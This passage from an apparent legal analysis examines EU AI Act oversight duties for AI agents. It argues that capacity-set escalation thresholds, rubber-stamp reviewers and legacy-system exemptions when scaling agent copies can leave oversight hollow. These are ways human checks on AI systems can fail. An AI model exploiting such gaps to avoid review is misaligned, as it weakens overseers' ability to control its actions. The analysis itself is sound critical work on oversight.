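The argument is most convincing when unanswered requests go through, because the reviewer can't overrule an action that has already run. It is weaker if the system denies unanswered requests, as *SARC* requires. Nothing then runs without approval, so a long queue makes the system useless to the people waiting but doesn't leave it uncontrolled. Reviewers may also oversee a system without ruling on each case, for instance by watching its overall behaviour and shutting it down. And since Article 14 is about design, having too few reviewers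 for a well-designed system may instead be the deployer's failure under Article 26.

A larger problem is that a threshold set by review capacity passes this test automatically. An organisation can always stabilise its queue by raising the threshold, and *SARC* accepts that reviewers' capacity should govern the escalation threshold. Reviewers who approve every case in five seconds will also keep the queue stable. A stable queue is therefore hardly any evidence that case-by-case oversight is working, although an unstable one is good evidence that it is failing.

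The word "commensurate" provides a better argument against capacity-set thresholds. If the threshold rises from 0.1% to 10% only because there are more agents, an action with a 5% chance of harm loses its review although its risk hasn't changed. It is hard to see how its oversight could be commensurate with its risk both before and after the change. A deployer might reply that sampling and automatic blocks are oversight too, or that "context of use" includes the number of cases. No regulator has had to choose between these readings, because the duty doesn't apply until December 2027.

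Neither article sets a minimum number of reviewers, a maximum caseload or a time limit for answering. "Necessary support" could reasonably include enough colleagues and enough time for each case, but Article 26 doesn't mention either. It leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures the developer has specified. It also has no equivalent of the US guidance that a bank's compliance resources should reflect its risk profile. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that companies often point to an organisation chart as proof of oversight. Such a chart can name a competent reviewer, but it doesn't show how many cases that reviewer has waiting.

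The developer's instructions could fill part of this gap. If they limited each reviewer to 100 cases a day, a deployer that assigned each reviewer 500 would breach its duty to follow them. Developers have little commercial reason to set such a limit, since it would make their product more expensive to use. The European Commission could also address staffing in guidance. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems count as high-risk, and leave the duties of developers and deployers to later guidelines.

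Companies could also increase the number of agents they run without coming under the Act's oversight duties. High-risk systems already in use before the duties begin are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private company could start using a CV-sifting agent in November 2027, later run a hundred times as many copies, and argue that it owed no oversight under these articles because it had changed the number of agents and not their design.
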